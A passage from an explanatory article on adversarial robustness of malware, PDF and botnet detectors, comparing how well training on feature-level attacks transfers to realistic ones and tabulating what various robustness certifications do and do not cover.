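To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks moved inputs through the feature space or, for text, through the network's internal representation. Training on unrealistic examples helped when they had moved in similar directions to the realistic ones and about as far. For malware, they had moved in different directions and a much shorter distance, and generating more of them didn't help.

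The botnet result is also the easiest kind of transfer, since the "realistic" attack there changes features too, under extra constraints. Modifying a real program can change many features at once, in ways that a feature-level attack doesn't imitate. PDFs may be an intermediate case when the features record the paths in a file, because inserting an object then changes the features fairly predictably. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that a feature-level attack evaded the monotone trees on every malicious test file, but none of the PDFs rebuilt from the altered features was still malicious.

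Quickly generated examples therefore worked best where realistic ones were also practical to generate. They gave little protection for Windows malware, where they would save a defender the most time.

### Common claims and their limits

| Claim | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certified for 134 byte changes | Any mixture of added, deleted and replaced bytes up to that number | A large appended block |
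| Certified for an inserted block half the file's size | A block of that size or smaller in the permitted places | Overwriting as many bytes, or inserting a larger block |
| Certified for a 20-token suffix | Shorter suffixes | Tokens in the middle, and rewording |
| Monotone under additions | Any amount of added content, as long as the original features remain | Deleting or replacing malicious content |
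| Verified for additions and for deletions | Each kind of change alone | Both in the same input, unless the detector is monotone |
| Certified within a limit on feature changes | Real changes whose effects on the features stay within the limit | Real changes with larger effects |
| Trained on a particular attack | Measured resistance to the attacks in the test | Stronger searches, new material and other kinds of change |
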